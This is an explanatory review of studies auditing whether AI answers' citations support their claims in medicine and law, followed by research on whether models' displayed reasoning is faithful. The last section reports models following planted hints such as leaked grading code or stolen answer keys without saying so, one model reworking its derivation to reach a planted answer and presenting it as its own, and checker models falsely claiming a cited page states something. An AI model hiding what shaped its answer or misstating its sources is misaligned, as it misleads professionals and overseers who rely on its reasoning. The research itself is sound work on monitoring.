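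SourceCheckup's figure for fully supported responses counts whole responses, so a single unsupported statement makes a response fail. If sources support 90% of statements and failures occur independently, a response with seven statements is fully supported only 48% of the time (0.9⁷ ≈ 0.48). A 50% failure rate for responses can therefore occur even when sources support most individual statements.

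SourceCheckup's figure and Zhang and colleagues' results cannot show a trend because the two tests differ. SourceCheckup looks for support in the cited web source, while theirs counts only the quoted words as support. The same answer could pass the first test and fail the second.

SourceCheckup also relies on a model judge. In the preprint *How well do LLMs cite relevant medical references?* (2024), GPT-4 agreed with doctors 88% of the time on whether a source was relevant. That is good for single statements, but errors add up over a whole response, since one wrong verdict can make an otherwise sound answer fail.

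### Real identifiers that lead to the wrong article

Much of the research on medical references tests only whether a source exists. *When fluency outpaces provenance* argues that the conventional way of displaying citations often establishes only that a source exists, and sometimes not even that. PubMed, the main index of biomedical papers, gives every paper an identifying number, so a checker can look up the number in a reference and see which paper it belongs to.

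In an August 2026 preprint on references in cardiology, Shin and colleagues had three models write 270 review articles with web search switched on, then checked all 8,050 references against PubMed, according to Yesil Science's news summary, *AI models fail at medical citations* (2026). The summary reports problems in 11.5% of references from GPT-5.5, 29.2% from Claude Opus 4.8 and 29.6% from Gemini 3.5 Flash. Only 0.6% of the errors were invented references. In 77% of the errors, the reference's identifying number was real but belonged to a different article.

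Yesil Science describes citations whose numbers lead to a different article as real papers cited for claims they never made. The test as described does not show this, because the number may be wrong in a reference whose title and authors are correct, and the article with that title may well support the claim.

Shin and colleagues also tried an automated checker on 270 references that experts had already assessed. It found 60 of the 62 problematic ones, including every invented or misattributed reference. Its specificity of 98.6% implies about three false alarms among the 208 sound references. This accuracy would make it useful to a journal editor, though only for this narrow task.

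Looking up an identifier only requires comparing two short records. Titles can be checked in a similar way on a large scale. *Fabricated citations* (Topaz, Roguin and Gupta, 2026) audited 2.5 million biomedical papers for references whose titles match no existing publication. As with court cases, it is harder to judge whether a cited paper supports a claim, because someone has to read the paper and compare its patients, dose and outcome with those in the claim.

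*OpenBioRQ* (2026), a set of unsolved biomedical research questions, includes an audit of whether three models' citations exist and whether they support the claims. Nearly all the citations existed, except those from GLM-5.1, whose invented citations were mostly clinical trial registration numbers. A model judge rated 37.4% of the 4,649 existing citations as supporting the claim, 46.7% as supporting part of it, and 15.9% as leading to the wrong paper. A second judge put the last figure at 10.6% for the same citations. Wrong papers were not detectably more common in answers that were otherwise poorly grounded, so readers cannot assume that an answer that looks sound cites the right papers.

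Results are much worse when a model has to recall identifiers from its training. Ahmed and colleagues gave three models 36 scenarios about rare nerve and muscle diseases and told them to give a PubMed number for every clinical claim. Claude Opus 4.6 did best, but of its 577 numbers, only 88 led to a paper on neuromuscular disease, while 455 led to a paper in an unrelated field and 34 matched no paper. To count among the 88, a paper only had to be on the right general subject. A doctor who only checks that the paper exists would accept 94% of the numbers.

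Ahmed and colleagues then built a system that answers from a database of medical facts already linked to papers. All 203 of its PubMed numbers led to papers in the right field, which is an improvement. They also report 99% "claim-support agreement" in an audit of 200 claims, but that figure counts every claim that the abstract did not contradict. By the model judge's ratings, the abstract directly established 53% of the claims. The full papers might establish more, but 53% is the audit's figure to compare with other studies of support. The system attached a citation to only 37% of its claims, though it stores the evidence behind the rest.

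AI answers also still contain invented references. *Evaluating the Citation Accuracy of ChatGPT-5* tested the default version of ChatGPT-5 on guidelines for bone and joint surgery and found 195 invented references among 2,736, or about 7%. Fewer than half of the references were correct in every detail. In *Accuracy, Relevance, and Redundancy of ChatGPT-5.3 References in Open Fracture Management*, reviewers could not verify 15 of 45 references, although all 45 came from one representative output.

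The length of the list may also matter. *Comparative evaluation of artificial intelligence–assisted literature search tools* found no invented references in lists of up to ten on cardiology topics. When the researchers asked for longer lists, ChatGPT-5 invented ten references, all after the eleventh position in a list and nine on one broad, emerging topic. A doctor who asks for twenty papers on a new treatment should check the later ones first.

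### Several papers from one trial

An answer can pass all of these checks and still overstate the evidence. One clinical trial often produces several papers, such as a main report followed by analyses of side effects or particular groups of patients. If an answer cites two of them for the statement that a drug works, both papers exist and support it, but a reader who thinks they report two separate trials will think the evidence is stronger than it is.

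*Recognizing Study Lineage Is Not Enough* (Krishna, Harit and colleagues, 2026) tested whether models mistake a second paper on the same trial for independent evidence. One example concerns erenumab, a drug for preventing migraine. The starting evidence was the main report of a trial called STRIVE. The researchers then added a later analysis of STRIVE and the main report of ARISE, a separate trial. When asked directly which added paper was independent, GPT-5.5 chose ARISE in all ten attempts. In separate calls, the researchers gave it only the two STRIVE papers and asked it to judge the combined evidence. It marked the later analysis as independent corroboration in all five attempts.

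When a new paper comes from a study already in the evidence, the number of studies stays the same, however much useful detail the paper adds. GPT-5.5 could identify the study behind the new paper when asked, but did not apply this rule when it weighed the evidence. It behaved the same way in examples about an asthma drug and a class of drugs for kidney disease.

In two later examples, Krishna and colleagues supplied study identifiers and told the model to group papers by trial. GPT-5.5's errors fell from four in five attempts to none, and it still gave credit to the independent trial. Because the identifiers and the instruction were added together, the test cannot separate their effects.

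This is early evidence. The study covers 14 clinical topics, but only a few test this mistake in isolation. Repeated attempts used the same text, so five errors in five attempts on erenumab amount to one consistent error. Other models gave mixed results, partly because many of their replies failed the format checks and were not scored.

This mistake is easier to catch than most cases where a citation doesn't support its claim, because clinical trials have registration numbers and both STRIVE papers lead to the same one. If a tool showed the number beside each citation, a doctor could see when two papers describe one trial.

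### Clinical search products

OpenEvidence is an AI search tool for medical questions, used mainly by doctors. According to *OpenEvidence*, a review of the product, the company claims it is built on peer-reviewed medical science, including material licensed from the *New England Journal of Medicine*.

The largest comparison is by Feng, Patel and colleagues (2026), in *Expert Evaluation of Clinical AI Tools on Real Point-of-Care Clinical Queries*. They took 620 questions that doctors had put to OpenEvidence and asked 149 practising doctors, matched by specialty, to compare pairs of answers without knowing which system had written them. The rivals were Claude Opus 4.8, Gemini 3.1 Pro and GPT-5.5. For each system, the researchers calculated a win difference:

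(wins − losses) ÷ comparisons

OpenEvidence came first on all five qualities that doctors compared. Its win difference was 24.7 percentage points for accuracy and 38.8 for source quality, its best result. When doctors compared its accuracy with that of GPT-5.5, they preferred OpenEvidence in 45.0% of comparisons and GPT-5.5 in 14.7%, and rated the rest as ties.

These ratings measure preference and are weak evidence about whether the citations support the answers. In the main analysis, the doctors rated source quality and verifiability from the text alone, without seeing the citations. Another group saw the citations and gave similar results, but the median time to submit a rating was 127 seconds, hardly enough to read two answers and open their sources. The doctors also agreed least about verifiability, with a kappa of 9%, compared with 23% to 38% for the other qualities. A kappa of 0% is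 the agreement expected by chance, and 100% is perfect agreement.

OpenEvidence had some advantages in the design. The questions came from its own users, and about half the doctors had accounts with it. It still led among doctors without accounts, but by less. It also led on questions from HealthBench, a public test of medical answers, with a win difference of 14.1 points for accuracy. The company sent out the surveys under a plan agreed with the researchers.

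Feng and colleagues also had three of the models rate the same pairs. The models generally ranked the same system first as the doctors did, but ordered the others quite differently, and GPT-5.5's rankings were on average slightly opposed to the doctors'. This is a reason to distrust a model's judgment of which of two medical answers is better. It doesn't undermine the judge that Zhang and colleagues used, which only had to compare one claim with a few quoted words.

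Two smaller studies compared the references that different models gave. In *Performance of 5 Large Language Models in Perioperative Consultation for Pediatric Hypospadias*, which concerns surgery for a birth defect of the penis, two reviewers could verify all 47 of OpenEvidence's citations. They could fully verify only three of Gemini 2.5 Pro's 40, mainly because 34 named a guideline without enough detail to find it. DeepSeek invented 13 of its 39. *Comparative Analysis of Six Large Language Models' Generative Ability* scored citations on eye surgery for whether they were real and relevant, and OpenEvidence again ranked first. These results suggest that a doctor can usually find the papers OpenEvidence cites, but neither study measured how often those papers establish the claims they are cited for.

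## Audits of citations in legal and policy answers

Legal research companies promised reliable citations before outsiders had systematically tested their tools. LexisNexis, for example, advertised "100% hallucination-free linked legal citations" for Lexis+ AI. In *Hallucination-Free?*, Magesh, Surani and colleagues (2025) reported the first preregistered test of such tools, having registered their questions before collecting any answers. They ran the test in spring 2024, so its error rates are for products that the companies have since updated or replaced.

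### The 2024 test of Lexis+ AI and Westlaw

Magesh and colleagues tested three products with 202 questions. Lexis+ AI and Westlaw's AI-Assisted Research both search large collections of cases and statutes. The third, Ask Practical Law AI from Westlaw's owner, Thomson Reuters, answers only from practical guides written by the company's lawyers. Eighty of the questions were general research questions, 70 depended on a particular court or a change in the law, 30 asked for simple facts about a case, and 22 contained a false premise.

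The researchers graded every response by hand. Applied to the tenant's question about appealing an eviction order, their scheme works like this:

| Response | Grade | Category |
|---|---|---|
| "21 days", citing the statute | correct and grounded | accurate |
| "21 days", with no citation | correct but ungrounded | incomplete |
| The tool declines to answer | refusal | incomplete |
| "21 days", citing a page about shop leases | correct but misgrounded | hallucinated |
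| "28 days", citing the old leaflet | incorrect | hallucinated |

A hallucination is therefore any response that contains a false statement or wrongly claims that a source supports a statement. This definition is stricter than a check against the retrieved documents, because the answer from the old leaflet would pass that check. It is more lenient about omissions, because an incomplete answer counts as correct if what it does say is right. For example, "21 days" would count as accurate even if it left out the extension for illness.

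| Tool | Accurate | Incomplete | Hallucinated | Average length |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Lexis+ AI | 65% | 18% | 17% | 219 words |
| Westlaw AI-Assisted Research | 42% | 25% | 33% | 350 words |
| Ask Practical Law AI | 20% | 62% | 17% | 175 words |

All three hallucinated less often than GPT-4 without search. A fourth person graded a sample of 48 responses without seeing the original grades, and matched them 85.4% of the time.

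Ask Practical Law AI matches Lexis+ AI's hallucination rate in the table mainly because it so often gave no usable answer. Excluding incomplete responses, 21% of Lexis+ AI's answers contained a hallucination, compared with about 45% for each of the Thomson Reuters products.

Westlaw's long answers also put it at a disadvantage, because the study, like SourceCheckup, scores each response as a whole. If Lexis+ AI's answers had been as long as Westlaw's, with the same number of errors per word, its 17% would have been about 26%. By this rough calculation, length explains about half the gap between them.

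Many of the errors are hard to see without reading the cited case. Westlaw's tool cited the Supreme Court's decision in *Robers v. United States* for the opposite of what the Court held. In another answer, it presented a company's announcement as a court's ruling. Lexis+ AI described a California rule on searching cars as good law and cited the decision that overturned it.

Westlaw's tool also sometimes stated a rule from an overruled case without citing the case. Magesh and colleagues suspect that the software added citations after the model wrote the text, and left out any case that carried Westlaw's red warning flag. If so, the lawyer saw the rule without a citation or the flag that would have warned them about the case.

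### What the companies replied

The first version of the study left out Westlaw's AI-Assisted Research because Thomson Reuters had turned down three requests for access. Magesh and colleagues tested Ask Practical Law AI instead. According to LawSites (2024), a legal technology news site, the company objected that nobody should use that product to research cases and statutes. The objection was fair. The company then provided access to the Westlaw tool, which answered accurately more often than Ask Practical Law AI but also hallucinated nearly twice as often.

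Thomson Reuters replied that its own tests showed about 90% accuracy on the kinds of questions its customers ask, according to an article reposted by Practice Source. Customers may well ask easier questions than the researchers did, but the researchers' questions with false premises do not explain the difference, because the tools did best on those. The company's figure is hard to assess without seeing the questions and how the answers were graded.

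LexisNexis told LawSites that its own analysis had found far fewer hallucinations and that the researchers had used a wider definition of the term. The company had also released a new version of Lexis+ AI in late April 2024, just after the tests. On its website, LexisNexis promoted the study as evidence that its product was better than its competitors', and repeated the promise of hallucination-free "linked" citations, by which it meant references that a user can open.

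That promise and a 17% hallucination rate can both be true, because a working link can lead to a source that the answer misrepresents. Magesh and colleagues point out that a tool could cite *Brown v. Board of Education* in answer to every question and still be free of hallucinations by the company's definition.

### Later tests of commercial tools

LLRX's *“Hallucinations” by West & Lexis AI?* (2026) argues that the study does not seem to apply to current products, since both companies have released new assistants. It also describes *U.S. v. Farris*, an April 2026 decision in which a federal appeals court criticised a lawyer over a brief prepared with one of the new assistants, Thomson Reuters's CoCounsel. The brief cited real authorities but contained false quotations and misleading arguments. One brief is not enough to estimate an error rate, but it shows that the newer tools' output still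 needs checking.

The best-known later comparison is *VLAIR* (2025), by Vals AI, a company that evaluates AI systems. It put 200 questions about US law to ChatGPT and three specialised products, Alexi, Counsel Stack and Midpage, and compared their answers with those of lawyers. Accuracy made up half of each score. LawSites (2025) reported that all four products outscored the lawyers and were within four points of one another. The products had more trouble with questions that covered several jurisdictions or asked about specific citations, according to *AI Tools Surpass Lawyers in Legal Research Accuracy, Vals Report Finds*.

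These results don't cover the products that Magesh and colleagues tested. Legal IT Insider's *Vals AI’s benchmarking report for legal research is out* noted that the market leaders were missing. According to Artificial Lawyer's *Vals Legal AI Research Eval* (2025), at least one major vendor had taken part but did not want its results published. If vendors can withhold their scores, the published scores will probably be better than those of the market as a whole. An earlier Vals report, from February 2025, included CoCounsel but tested it on tasks such as summarising documents and extracting information from them, not on legal research. A lawyer also cannot tell from a combined score how often the cited cases support the answer.

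### Using models to check citations

A model could also check citations for these errors. *Who Checks the Citations?* (2026) argues that better drafting models will not remove the need for such checks. It found no consistent fall in the rate of hallucinated legal citations across eight generations of ChatGPT. Courts are also receiving more filings, with more citations in each.

The researchers tested possible checkers on 1,300 excerpts from legal briefs in which they had planted errors. The best checker scored 68.8% on F1, which combines the share of errors it caught with the share of its flags that were right. A checker that caught 69% of the errors and was right in 69% of its flags would get about that score. Every system did worst on real cases cited for claims they do not support. *LegalCiteBench (2026)* tests a different skill, which is whether models can recall and correct citations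 from 1,000 US court opinions without looking anything up.

Verma (2026), in *Is this Citation on Point?*, examined that problem in more detail, using about 2,000 citations from US court opinions and 750 from legal briefs. He altered some of them by replacing the cited case with one from an unrelated document, replacing it with another case cited earlier in the same opinion, or changing only the page number. A model then read the citing passage and the cited page, or the whole case if the citation gave no page, and decided whether the citation supported the passage.

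Verma tested fourteen model configurations. The table shows the percentage of altered citations that five of them caught, and the percentage of valid citations they wrongly flagged (false alarms).

| Model | Unrelated case (opinions) | Case from the same opinion | Wrong page (opinions) | Wrong page (briefs) | False alarms (opinions) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.4 with reasoning | 99.8 | 90.3 | 59.8 | 82.0 | 13.1 |
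| GPT-5.4 without reasoning | 99.6 | 90.2 | 48.5 | 64.0 | 15.6 |
| GPT-4o | 99.8 | 91.6 | 60.6 | 79.6 | 34.9 |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 99.7 | 88.5 | 56.3 | 82.7 | 11.0 |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 99.2 | 81.2 | 36.5 | 54.0 | 4.1 |

Across all fourteen, the models caught 93% to 100% of the unrelated cases. They caught 37% to 61% of the wrong pages in court opinions and 52% to 83% of those in briefs. Verma suggests briefs may make narrower claims, which would make a wrong page easier to notice, but he did not test this.

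The 93% to 100% range overstates how well models would catch a wrong case in practice, because a lawyer or drafting tool that cites the wrong case will probably choose one on the same subject. For cases taken from the same opinion, the range was 74% to 93%.

### Why the models accept the wrong page

Pages from the same case usually concern the same dispute and often the same area of law. Verma found that models treated this overlap in topic as support for a point, without checking whether the page made that point.

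In one example, a court had supported the principle that courts must read a company's statements in context by citing page 364 of a decision about bonds for one of Donald Trump's casinos. Verma changed the page number to 371, where the decision discusses competition among casinos in Atlantic City. GPT-5 accepted the citation and falsely claimed that the page "explicitly says" that the court must consider an alleged misrepresentation in context.

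For about two-thirds of the wrong pages that GPT-5 missed, it wrote in its explanation that the page expressly stated something that was not there. A lawyer who read only the explanation would probably become more confident in the citation.

Most of the passages with a wrong page number included a direct quotation, and in 92% of those that GPT-5 accepted, the quoted words were missing from the cited page. Ordinary software could flag these citations without using a model, through a character-by-character comparison like the one Zhang and colleagues used for medical guidelines. It would need the text of the cited page, however, and *Who Checks the Citations?* warns that public collections of court decisions have incomplete official page numbers.

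Verma also tried a stricter prompt, which told the models to look for quoted words and not to accept a page just because it was on the right topic. With this prompt, the models caught 10 to 28 percentage points more of the wrong pages in court opinions, but they also flagged more valid citations. Gemini 2.5 Flash's false alarm rate tripled from 12% to 36%. The tradeoff was much better for Claude Opus 4.6, which caught 51.5% of the wrong pages, up from 36.5%, while its false alarm rate rose only from 4.1% to 5.1%.

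These figures have two limitations. First, some of the altered pages may have supported the passage after all, in which case the models were right to accept them. Three legal analysts labelled 23 citations from each collection and agreed with Verma's labels 88% of the time for opinions and 84% for briefs. Second, a wrong page number is a less serious error than a misrepresented case, because the case may support the claim a few pages away. Verma used wrong page numbers as a controlled test of whether a model checks for the exact point. His early experiments with closely related cases, such as one that criticises another, suggest that errors involving such cases may be even harder to catch.

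### Checking fifty citations

Suppose a lawyer asks GPT-5.4 with reasoning to check 50 citations, five of which have the wrong page number. At Verma's rates for court opinions, the model would catch about three of the five wrong citations (5 × 59.8%) and wrongly flag about six of the 45 valid ones (45 × 13.1%).

The model flags about nine citations for the lawyer, and three of them are wrong. If she opens only the flagged pages, she does less than a fifth of the full check, but she misses two wrong citations among the 41 that the model passed. She can find those only by opening the pages for the 41 as well.

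Other models and prompts change the balance. The table uses the same document and Verma's rates for court opinions.

| Checker | Wrong citations caught (of 5) | False alarms (of 45) | Wrong citations missed |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.4 with reasoning | 3.0 | 5.9 | 2.0 |
| The same, stricter prompt | 3.7 | 8.8 | 1.3 |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 1.8 | 1.8 | 3.2 |
| The same, stricter prompt | 2.6 | 2.3 | 2.4 |

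Claude Opus 4.6 wastes less of the lawyer's time but misses more errors. Most of GPT-5.4's flags are wrong because this document has far more valid citations than faulty ones. If 25 of the 50 page numbers were wrong, GPT-5.4 would raise about 18 flags, and 15 of them would be correct.

As with GANDR's Critic, the lawyer can use the flags to decide which pages to open first, but not which ones to skip. Verma did not measure how much time this saves the lawyer.

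### Right answers with weak evidence

A test that grades only the final answer cannot detect these errors. *When Citations Mislead?* (2026) points out that the usual legal benchmarks rarely test whether a cited authority directly supports each claim. *L-MARS* (Yuan and Wang, 2026) measured answer accuracy separately from the support for each claim.

L-MARS is a legal question-answering system that searches the web. In its fullest version, a model judges whether the search results are strong enough to settle the question and triggers another search if they are not. Yuan and Wang compared this version with simpler ones on 100 multiple-choice questions from the US bar exam. GPT-5.4-mini wrote the answers, and Gemini 2.5 Flash compared each claim with the web page it cited.

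| Method | Correct answers | Claims fully supported | Citation does not support the claim | No citation |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| No search | 74% | 0% | 0% | 99% |
| One search | 71% | 11% | 51% | 34% |
| Repeated search with a judge | 76% | 24% | 54% | 13% |
| Search with repair of broken links | 69% | 23% | 36% | 37% |

The remaining claims had partial support or a link that did not work.

With only 100 questions, the differences in accuracy are too small to mean much, so accuracy alone gives a law firm little reason to choose one method over another. Repeated search more than doubled the share of supported claims compared with a single search. With repeated search, the system chose the right answer about three times in four, but more than half of its claims still had a citation that did not support them.

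These rates may be low partly because the questions came from the bar exam, which mostly tests how well candidates apply established rules. GPT-5.4-mini could already answer most of them without searching. The system also searched the open web with its connection to a database of court decisions switched off, so the rates do not apply to a commercial tool with its own legal library.

The last method was meant to fix broken links. After drafting an answer, the system looked for a new source for each claim with a broken link, and removed the citation if it found none. Broken links fell from 2.4% of claims to 0.9%, but claims with no citation rose from 13% to 37%.

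Yuan and Wang also compare their low rate of broken links with the "17–33% hallucinated citations" in the study by Magesh and colleagues. The two rates are not comparable, because Magesh and colleagues counted hallucinated responses, not broken links.

The support figures depend on the model that graded the claims. A person who labelled 65 claims without seeing the model's labels agreed with the model less often than Yuan and Wang had required in advance. Much of the disagreement was about whether a web page could be opened, which can change from one day to the next. Agreement was better on whether a page supported a claim, but still below the required level. Yuan and Wang therefore ask readers to rely on the comparisons between methods, not on the absolute rates.

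### Questions about policy and current rules

There is less evidence on government and policy work than on legal research. Officials often need to know what a regulation or government programme currently requires, but Verma's test includes only citations to court decisions.

Yuan and Wang come closer with 50 multiple-choice questions on current US rules in areas such as tax, immigration, employment and privacy. About 70% of the questions rely mainly on government or court sources. One is about the status of Executive Order 14110, President Biden's order on AI. A model without search got it wrong because its training data was out of date.

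On these questions, searching improved accuracy from 84% to at least 90%, although 50 questions are too few to be sure of a difference that small. Citation quality varied much more. A system that searched once and then wrote its answer got 90% of the questions right, and so did GPT-5.4-mini with its built-in web search. On a citation measure that combines precision and recall, the first system scored 0.75 out of 1. The second scored 0.22 because most of its citations led to pages that did not support the claims.

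An official who tested both tools on questions with known answers would have rated the two equally. The difference between the tools would have mattered later, when she had to show a minister or a court where an answer came from.

Other audits cover public questions more generally. DeepTRACE examines how answer engines and deep-research agents, which search many sources and write a long report, handle contested questions. The European Broadcasting Union has studied AI answers about the news. Neither audit directly tests a tool such as AVA-AI, which answers professionals' questions from a fixed collection of reports.

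Checking citations one at a time also cannot show whether an answer to a contested question relies on sources from only one side. Suppose the ministry that plans to close rural post offices asks an AI system what happened in other countries. The answer cites five reports, and each one supports the claim attached to it. If all five come from governments that were defending their own closures, the answer would score 100% for citation recall and still give the official a one-sided picture.

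To notice this, she would need to know which reports the search found and why the system chose these five. Karnatak and colleagues say users must be able to check this, and whether each source supports its claim, before relying on an answer. They also argue that she should be able to challenge the answer, for example by asking for evidence from people who lost their local post office.

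## Tests of whether displayed reasoning can be relied on

A lawyer can check a citation against the cited document. Reasoning steps often don't cite a document, so researchers test them in other ways. Some test faithfulness by changing the question and checking whether the steps reflect the change. Others ask doctors or lawyers to mark each step right or wrong. An answer can do well on one test and badly on the other.

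### Planting a hint

Suppose a doctor describes a patient with sudden breathlessness and a swollen calf after knee surgery, and the system suggests a pulmonary embolism. She starts a new conversation, repeats the question and adds that a senior colleague suspects pneumonia. This time the system answers "pneumonia". Its reasoning steps include the breathlessness and the recent hospital stay, but not the colleague's opinion. That opinion was the only change to the question, so it probably changed the answer, but the doctor could not learn this from the steps.

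Researchers call a model's displayed reasoning steps a chain of thought, or CoT. In *Language Models Don't Always Say What They Think* (2023), Turpin and colleagues introduced a kind of experiment that tests whether a CoT reveals what influenced the answer. They added biasing features to hard reasoning questions, such as an opinion from a supposed expert, or worked examples in which the position of the correct answer followed a pattern. According to Young's *Lie to Me* (2026), these features systematically shifted the models' answers, but the explanations did not mention them.

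Lanham and colleagues, in *Measuring Faithfulness in Chain-of-Thought Reasoning* (2023), changed a Claude model's reasoning steps instead of the question. They cut the reasoning short, inserted mistakes or reworded it, and then had the model answer. If a serious mistake in the steps doesn't change the answer, the model probably did not depend on them. *Dissociation of Faithful and Unfaithful Reasoning in LLMs* (2024) reports that models could still reach the correct answer after such changes. According to Young, how much answers depended on the steps varied substantially between tasks, so a result from one task is weak evidence about another.

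Chen, Benton and colleagues built on Turpin's method in *Reasoning Models Don't Always Say What They Think* (2025), using six types of hint. Young repeated their test on twelve models that anyone can download, as follows:

1. The model answers a multiple-choice question with no hint.
2. The model answers the same question with a hint that points to a wrong option.
3. If the model switches to that option, Young counts the hint as having influenced it.
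4. A model judge reads the steps and decides whether they acknowledge the hint.

The faithfulness rate is then:

influenced answers whose steps acknowledge the hint ÷ all influenced answers

One hint attributes the wrong option to a Stanford professor, and another describes it as the model's own choice in an earlier conversation. Three more present it as the answer in the question's metadata, the answer an automatic grader expects, or the one in a stolen answer key. The sixth moves the wrong option to first place without adding any text.

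The rate covers only the answers that a hint changed, so a low rate doesn't mean that most of a model's answers have an undisclosed influence. If a hint changes 20 answers out of 100 and the reasoning steps mention it in five of those, the rate is 25%, but only 15 of the 100 answers have an undisclosed influence.

### Rates for models from 2025 and 2026

The table gives the two rates from the 2025 study, as Young reports them, and some of his own. In his main scoring method, Claude Sonnet 4 judged whether the reasoning steps relied on the hint. In the other, software first searched for telltale words such as "professor", and three model judges voted on the remaining cases.

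| Model | Tested by | Main rate | Rate with word search |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude 3.7 Sonnet | Chen, Benton and colleagues | 25% | not used |
| DeepSeek-R1 | Chen, Benton and colleagues | 39% | not used |
| DeepSeek-R1 | Young | 74.8% | 94.8% |
| DeepSeek-V3.2-Speciale | Young | 89.9% | 97.6% |
| Qwen3.5-27B | Young | 68.3% | 98.9% |
| Seed-1.6-Flash | Young | 39.7% | 37.1% |

DeepSeek-R1's faithfulness rate nearly doubled between the two studies. Young's suggested explanations are that his hints were more explicit, that the hosted model may have changed, and that his judge used a broader definition of acknowledgement. *Hint based CoT faithfulness evals still mostly work*, which reports an informal rerun on thirty models by an automated research system from Redwood Research, also suggests that the judge affected the rate. The rate for the same DeepSeek-R1 transcripts was far lower when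 Claude 3 Opus judged them than when Claude Opus 4.8 did, and was close to the original 39%.

The two judges disagreed, for example, about a case in which an 87-year-old woman refuses insulin. DeepSeek-R1's steps describe her as competent and note that doctors generally respect a competent patient's refusal. Its answer was nevertheless to seek a court order for a guardian, the option that leaked grading code pointed to. Opus 4.8 classified the steps as disclosing the use of the code, but Claude 3 Opus did not. Whichever judge is right, a doctor could see that the answer conflicts with much of the reasoning before it.

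The rate of acknowledgment also varied with the type of hint. In Young's main results, it was 79.4% of influenced answers for the stolen answer key, 53.9% for the professor's opinion, and 35.5% for the model's supposed earlier answer. The last two hints most resemble professional use, where a lawyer may mention the conclusion she expects or ask the same question twice. With the word search, the rate for the professor's opinion was 97.3%, because the steps nearly always mentioned the professor but often did not show that the answer depended on that opinion.

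A reader who sees only the final answer learns much less. In a rougher keyword search, Young found acknowledgements in about 87.5% of reasoning traces but only 28.6% of final answers. For GPT-OSS-120B, the figures were 93% and 0%.

Anthropic had said in the safety documents for some recent Claude models that these tests no longer worked because the models rarely followed the hints. In the rerun, all thirty models, including Claude Fable 5 and GPT-5.6, still followed some wrong hints. Claude Sonnet 4.5 almost never followed a user's wrong opinion but followed leaked grading code more often. The GPT-5.6 models followed wrong hints fairly often and rarely mentioned them. However, the newest Claude models and all the GPT and Gemini models return only summaries of their reasoning, so the raw reasoning may have mentioned some hints that the summaries left out.

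Models were also less likely to disclose a hint when it was correct. The median gap was 34 percentage points, and it was still 19 after the researchers removed questions that a model could sometimes answer without the hint. So if the doctor's suspicion is right, the model may repeat it and give steps that read like an independent second opinion.

### When the model needs the steps

A model can follow a professor's suggestion without working anything out, so it has no need to write about it. A harder clue may force the model to write out its reasoning. METR, an organisation that evaluates AI models, tested this in *CoT May Be Highly Informative Despite "Unfaithfulness"* (August 2025), using maths problems that were too hard for the models to solve and giving a clue to each answer. Some of the 131 clues stated the answer outright, while others required work, such as counting the characters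 in a phrase and adding 4,002.

METR examined 21,272 runs in which a model had to write out steps to use the clue. Only three were plausible cases of the model neither showing its working nor mentioning the clue.

This standard is looser than the one in the hint experiments. In one of METR's illustrations, the model writes that it saw a calculation in a dream and then carries it out correctly. METR counts this as faithful in a relaxed sense, because the steps show the calculation, but not in a strict sense, because they misstate where it came from. By the strict definition, models were unreliable even with complex clues. A lawyer could use such steps to check how a model counted the days to a deadline, but the steps might not reveal that the model took the starting date from her client's email instead of the court record.

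METR also had OpenAI's o3 read a model's reasoning steps and guess whether the model had used a clue. o3 caught 99.3% of the answers that used a clue and cleared 96.2% of those that didn't. If ten answers in 1,000 used a clue, a detector with these rates would catch nearly all ten and wrongly flag about 38 others. A developer could review those roughly 48 answers by hand. But the rates may not hold in ordinary use, because METR had to write an unnatural prompt to stop the models from ignoring the clues.

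*CoTs remain monitorable when being unfaithful requires computation* (Dhoot, Hao and Roe, 2026) reports a similar comparison on eleven models, following a design that Emmons and colleagues (2025) had used only on Google's Gemini models. The simple hint gave a wrong answer in the question's metadata. The complex hint gave a rule for working out the wrong answer, such as the remainder when X + D is divided by four. Counting letters from A = 0, X is 23 and D is 3, so the sum is 26, the remainder is 2, and the hint points to option C.

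Dhoot and colleagues measured how often each model followed the hint without mentioning it, then subtracted how often the model chose the same option without a hint. With the simple hint, the difference ranged from 3 percentage points for gpt-oss-120b to 38 for GPT-5.5. With the complex hint, the difference fell to 5 points for GPT-5.5 and was close to zero for most models. Claude Opus 4.8 still followed complex hints often, but almost always disclosed doing so.

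The experiment cannot show why silent following fell. A model may have been unable to work out the hint, or less likely to act on it once it had to write out the calculation. The tasks that require written steps also differ between models. On multiplication problems, writing out steps raised GPT-5.5's accuracy by 44 to 56 percentage points but Opus 4.8's by at most 12. As models get better at silent calculation, fewer tasks will require written steps.

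Even so, the models usually wrote out the working when they didn't need to. Dhoot and colleagues suspect that training encourages this habit, and warn that different training could remove it. They also tested successive versions of OLMo-3, whose developers publish its intermediate stages. After an early stage of training, it often worked out the right answer, noted that the planted one differed, and wrote that it would go with the planted one. After the next stage, it followed hints less often (15% of the time instead of 19%), but concealed this in 57% of those cases instead of 43%. It tended to rework its derivation until it reached the planted answer, then present the result as its own.

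### Whether the steps count as an explanation

Barez, Wu and colleagues (2025) argue in *Chain-of-Thought Is Not Explainability* that displayed reasoning steps can mislead and are neither necessary nor sufficient for trustworthy interpretability. If they are right, a hospital should not assume that a plausible list of steps shows how an AI system reached a diagnosis.

One objection to tests that use planted hints is that the hints are artificial, so *Chain-of-Thought Reasoning In The Wild Is Not Always Faithful* (2025) studied ordinary questions without them. Giving the same answer to two opposite questions, with a different argument each time, is a sign of unfaithful reasoning. For example, a model might answer "yes" both when asked whether the first of two contracts is older and when asked whether the second is. The study found that models trained to reason were generally more faithful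 than others, but still not entirely faithful.

Zaman and Srivastava argue in *Is Chain-of-Thought Really Not Explainability?* that the hint test wrongly counts incomplete steps as unfaithful. A model's computation is spread over many parts of a network, so any short account in words must leave things out. In some of the models they tested, more than half of the chains of thought that failed the hint test were faithful by other measures. Models also mentioned the hint much more often when they were given more computation.

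The distinction between unfaithful and merely incomplete steps is sound, but it doesn't help the doctor much. If the senior colleague's opinion changed the diagnosis, she needed to know about that influence above all others, and the steps left it out.

A different reply is that steps can be useful without being a full explanation. *A Pragmatic Way to Measure Chain-of-Thought Monitorability* (2025) defines monitorability as whether a monitor (a person or another model) can tell from a model's steps that the model is taking dangerous actions. If an action requires reasoning, that reasoning must appear in a form the monitor can read. METR's results support this view, and Young attributes a similar one to Baker and colleagues at OpenAI. *Chain of Thought Monitorability* (2025) adds that when a prompt tells an ordinary model to reason, its steps are under the same pressure to look helpful as the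 rest of its output. This is some reason to trust them less than the steps of models built to reason.

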